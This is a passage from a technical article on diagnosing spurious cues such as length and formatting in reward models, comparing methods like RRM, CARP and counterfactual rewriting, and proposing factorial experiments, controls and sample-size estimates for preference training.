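E[σ(Δ(x) − Δ₂)] = ½

where the average runs over prompts that could have produced the two responses. Once Δ₂ is subtracted, the model has no preference between the responses on average unless it knows the prompt. Suppose the gap is 3 under the pair's own prompt and 1, 1 and −1 under three others, all equally likely. Then Δ₂ is 1, which leaves a prompt-related gap of 2 for the original prompt. A binary search finds Δ₂ without training another model.

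Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by its probability of producing the responses, so two answers about ibuprofen should be scored mostly under medical prompts. A preference for long medical answers then counts as prompt-free, whether or not it is justified. If the responses are very specific, nearly all the weight could fall on the original prompt, and the whole gap between their scores would count as prompt-free. The split between prompt-free and prompt-specific preference therefore depends on how a developer approximates the weights.

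During training, the method updates the reward model first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and puts the others back for later. Mao and colleagues tested it on data in which the longer response won 80% of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, over three seeds. For another dataset, they copied half the pairs, reversed the labels on the copies and added a request for the longest or shortest possible response that justified the reversal. On this dataset, ordinary training gave 46.4% and the new method gave 51.6%. Ordinary training on the original pairs alone gave 52.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these results from small models are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its practical value.

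The results with larger models and ordinary data are more useful. Accuracy rose from 72% to 82% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 300,000 public pairs. But these pairs had no planted bias, so the gain doesn't show which artefacts the method removed.

### Adding responses from other prompts

Another approach retrains the reward model on mismatched examples. In *RRM* ("robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) divide the causes of a label into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both responses, and an artefact, which depends only on the responses. If the two always occur together, ordinary pairs can't show which one determines the label.

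To separate them, the method combines each pair with the responses from two other randomly chosen pairs. This gives 14 new comparisons under the original prompt:

- In eight of them, one response belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't. The one that belongs wins, even if it was the rejected response in its own pair.
- In the other six, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

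Suppose exactly one response in every original pair contains a stock phrase, and that response wins 80% of the time. In the new comparisons, the phrase is equally common among winners and losers. Over all 15 comparisons, responses with the phrase win 53% of the time against responses without it, counting a tie as half a win. If a score depends only on whether the phrase is present, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap between responses with and without it falls from 1.39 to 0.13.

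A real preference should survive this retraining, a cue that ignores the prompt should weaken, and an offset should make no difference. But the added data don't rule out cues that depend on the prompt. A flexible model can fit all 15 comparisons and keep the cue by ranking relevant responses above irrelevant ones, treating two irrelevant ones as tied, and using the phrase to decide between two relevant ones. A preference for length on medical prompts can survive in the same way. The causal diagram also has no separate place for such a cue, because it treats anything that depends on the prompt as contextual signal.

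Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9b-it as a reward model on 700,000 original pairs, with and without a filtered selection of the new comparisons. They then used each reward model to label responses for DPO.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
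| DPO model, length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 52.5 |
| DPO model, average response length in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The gain on AlpacaEval 2 is large, but much of it could come from reducing length bias. ODIN, a reward model that separates only length from quality, led to a score of 48.3. Leaving out the ties hardly mattered; the score without them was 51.7.

The results by category are less stable. Lu and colleagues reproduced the method on 70,000 pairs with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and average accuracy rose again. But safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0% and reasoning accuracy rose from 82.9% to 91.4%, the reverse of the original pattern. Their model used a Bradley-Terry score, which has no natural way to represent ties, whereas the original model read both responses together. A developer who uses this kind of augmentation should check accuracy on each type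 of prompt afterward.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, uses the decoder described earlier, which predicts a prompt's embedding from a response. If raters prefer responses that address the prompt, the chosen response should have the lower prediction error. A cue unrelated to the prompt should produce no consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses' errors. A prompt that is hard to reconstruct from any response raises both errors, so the effect mostly cancels when they are compared.

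The overall figure near 50% reported earlier doesn't seem to hide large, opposite effects. The chosen response had the lower error in 53% of helpfulness pairs, 47% of maths pairs and 46% of safety pairs, with standard errors of about 5 points. The measure can still help to counteract cues, since Lu and colleagues add it to the reward model's loss:

−log σ(r_w − r_l + k(e_w − e_l))

Here e is the prediction error and k sets the strength of the correction, which has the same form as the fixed length term discussed earlier. The fitted score becomes the ordinary score minus k times e, which favours responses that reveal what the user asked.

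CARP raised the 9-billion-parameter model's overall RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for the reproduction of RRM. RRM did slightly better with the 2-billion-parameter model, scoring 75.5% against CARP's 74.5%. CARP lowered safety accuracy at both sizes, even though Lu and colleagues switched off the correction when the chosen response had a much higher error, which is often the case for refusals.

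Like random prompt swaps, the method can miss cues tied to a type of prompt. For example, if a long and a short answer about ibuprofen reveal the question equally well, the correction does not change the preference for the longer one. An answer that gives the wrong dose may also reveal the question perfectly.

### Editing one feature of a response

A developer who already suspects that a feature biases the reward model can test this more directly by editing the feature. For example, a language model can be instructed to rewrite a response as a list and change nothing else, and the reward model then scores both versions under the same prompt. If the score depends on content, it should hardly change, but if the reward model uses lists as a cue, the list version should score higher, perhaps only on some types of prompt.

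An offset cancels here, but not when a developer compares the average score of all responses that contain lists with the average of all those that don't. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that a regression of scores on features has the same weakness and derives a centred version that offsets don't affect.

The main difficulty is that edits change more than intended. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the first letter. One such review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the corrected version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the initial vowel did not account for the 2-point difference.

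To fix this, the researchers compared the first rewrite with the second, so that both versions had been through the same process. As they made the typos more frequent, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite moved away from zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The correction assumes that unintended changes follow the same distribution whichever way the feature is edited, and that their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. Typo corrections probably satisfy both assumptions. Edits to length are less likely to, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. A developer should therefore read a sample of the edits, especially in maths and code, where a small change can make an answer wrong.

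Reber and colleagues tested several public reward models and found that the estimated effect of length was much larger when they compared average scores than when they rewrote responses twice. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. One model was designed to reduce length bias, among other problems, but it improved on its predecessor less than the averages had indicated.

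Both adding and removing a feature gives stronger evidence than doing only one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a suspected feature to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, then checks whether both scores move as expected. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises the formatting, verbosity or tone of the chosen response and records how often it then loses to the rejected one. Counting these reversals is useful because a score can change noticeably without changing which response wins.

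These tests can't show whether the preference is justified unless people judge the edited pairs too. In the experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. A feature that sways only the model is probably an artefact. If it also sways people, it may reflect a shared preference, as with lists, or a habit of human raters. Expert votes help where ordinary raters can't check the content.

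Splitting the 100 human-judged pairs per feature among five prompt types would leave 20 pairs per type and a standard error of about 11 points, too large to detect any but the strongest prompt-dependent cues.

A reward model can also pass an edit test and still cause problems in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO, with and without a length penalty, on four seeds per setting. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The paper proves that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature. After correcting a cue, a developer should therefore measure accuracy and several untargeted features on responses generated by the newly trained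 model.

### A factorial test of the loss

Prompt swaps and edits can identify a cue, but they can't explain why one loss beats another. The following design is a proposal for doing so. It varies three things at once, with two options for each, which gives eight combinations:

- **Loss:** DPO or the plain pointwise loss, both applied to the same implicit reward.
- **Pairs:** the upper or the lower half of four rated responses to each prompt.
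- **Size:** a smaller or a larger model from one family.

If the four responses to an UltraFeedback prompt have average ratings of 4.5, 4.0, 2.5 and 2.0, the first two form the upper pair and the last two form the lower pair. The developer keeps only prompts where the rating gaps in the two pairs are equal and above zero. The set of upper pairs and the set of lower pairs then have the same prompts and rating gaps, but different levels of quality.

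Models trained on the upper pairs will probably write better responses with either loss, so the useful measure is DPO's score minus the pointwise loss's score. The table shows the difference to expect under each explanation, assuming a pilot on ordinary pairs has found a clear DPO lead only in the larger model.

| Explanation | Small, upper pairs | Small, lower pairs | Large, upper pairs | Large, lower pairs |
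|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing offsets uses capacity | About 0 | About 0 | Positive | Positive |
| Anchoring protects good responses | Negative | 0 or positive | Negative | 0 or positive |
| DPO gains more from a length cue that the judge likes, found mainly in the lower pairs | About 0 | Positive | About 0 | Positive |
| Earlier gaps came from unequal tuning | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

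The anchoring explanation follows from likelihood displacement, which does more harm when both responses are good. The pointwise loss should therefore have an advantage on the upper pairs, but on the lower pairs losing probability may do no harm.

The anchoring and length explanations both predict that DPO does better on the lower pairs, so chat scores alone may not separate them. A benchmark scored by a program, such as IFEval, would help, because any lead due to a judge's preference for longer responses should disappear there. The developer should also report how often the longer response is preferred in each set. A combination of causes could produce a pattern that matches none of the rows.

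Quality level is also an imperfect stand-in for offset. Every implicit reward is zero before training, so both sets start with an offset of zero under either loss. The capacity explanation concerns differences in offset between prompts, and raising the quality of every pair doesn't necessarily create such differences. A third set could use upper pairs for some types of prompt and lower pairs for others, much as the toy experiment raised both qualities on about half its prompts.

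Strong models are also likely to have written more of the higher-scoring responses, so the two sets may differ in style, length and how similar the paired responses are. A half-point gap between two excellent answers may not mean the same thing as a half-point gap between two poor ones. The developer can match the sets on length and on which models wrote the responses, but each extra condition leaves fewer prompts. If few prompts remain after matching, generating new responses would be safer.

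### Controls

To tell a general preference from an artefact of one type of prompt, the developer should leave a whole type out of training and test on it. A general preference should still predict choices on the omitted type, while a cue tied to another type may not. Holding out prompts at random is not enough, because a preference for long medical answers will also predict choices on unseen medical prompts. Even leaving out a whole type isn't conclusive, since users may really want different things from different types of answer.

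Shuffling the labels shows what training does without any preference to learn. Within each type of prompt, the developer swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in a random half of the pairs. This keeps the mix of prompts and responses but removes the information in the labels, apart from chance correlations. If DPO still produces longer answers than the pointwise loss, raters' preferences can't explain that difference.

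A reward model trained on shuffled labels may still show a bias. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels in the helpful and harmless data before training reward models. With half of the labels swapped, accuracy fell to chance, but the correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels. An experiment should therefore compare a bias with the one measured after shuffling, rather than with zero. In the same paper, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, so accuracy alone may not reveal substantial changes in the data.

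The opposite check is to plant a cue and see whether a test finds it. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses, and Wang and colleagues planted a phrase that agreed with the user. To check whether a test can find prompt-dependent cues, a developer could plant a phrase in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses to medical prompts, and in equal shares of chosen and rejected responses to other prompts. If a random prompt swap misses the planted phrase, its failure to find a cue in the original data is little evidence that none exists.

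Each loss also needs the same number of tuning runs. Suppose all settings are equally good and their scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 24 runs will score about 1.95 points above the mean, and the best of six about 1.27. A loss tuned with 24 runs would therefore appear about 0.7 points better than one tuned with six, purely by luck. The developer should choose settings on separate prompts and then retrain each winner with new seeds. With 12 settings per combination and five new seeds, the factorial design needs 136 runs.

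### How many prompts are enough

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If a model wins on 25% of them, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75/805) = 0.0153

or about 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 3 points either way. This is an approximation, because the benchmark uses the judge's probabilities instead of plain wins, and the length correction adds a regression.

The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their results are independent, so it must exceed 4.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. But both models answer the same prompts and tend to do well on the same ones. If their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.5 points. Researchers should therefore report the comparison prompt by prompt, which requires no extra training.

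RRM's 19-point gain is far larger than this kind of noise. But when Lu and colleagues used CARP to pick the best of eight responses, the length-corrected score rose from 48.3 to 49.9, a gain smaller than the standard error of a single score near 50%. The 0.5-point gap between pairwise and pointwise losses for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model is also too small to interpret on its own.

The factorial design needs more prompts because it compares DPO's lead on the upper pairs with its lead on the lower ones. That difference involves four models, and its standard error is about 3.1 points if their results are independent. The developer would need about 14,700 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, or half as many if all four models' results correlate at 0.5. At that scale, a cheap task scored by a program is more practical than one scored by a judge.

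Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging five seeds per combination leaves a standard error of 0.9 points on the same comparison. Testing five seeds on the same 805 prompts is also not equivalent to testing on 4,025 separate prompts, because an unusual set of prompts affects every seed.

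| Result pattern | Most likely diagnosis | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap survives under prompts of every type | A cue that ignores the prompt | Faults visible in the response alone |
| The gap survives only under prompts of the same type | A prompt-dependent cue | A justified preference for that type |
| The gap disappears under every other prompt | A preference specific to the question | A very low score for anything off topic |
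| The pair's average score moves but the gap doesn't | An offset | Unfamiliar combinations of prompt and response |
| An edit changes the model's choice but not people's | An artefact in the reward model | An edit that damaged the content in a way people missed |
| An edit changes both choices | A shared preference | A habit of human raters |
| DPO leads equally on upper and lower pairs, but only in the larger model | Capacity spent on offsets | Scores too low in the smaller model to show a gap |
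| DPO leads only on lower pairs, including on program-checked tasks | Anchoring helps when both responses are good | Differences in style or similarity between the two sets |
| DPO leads on judged chat but not on program-checked tasks | A cue that the judge likes | A real gain in qualities the program can't check |
| The difference between losses remains with shuffled labels | An effect of training on the text itself | Labels that still favour a cue by chance |
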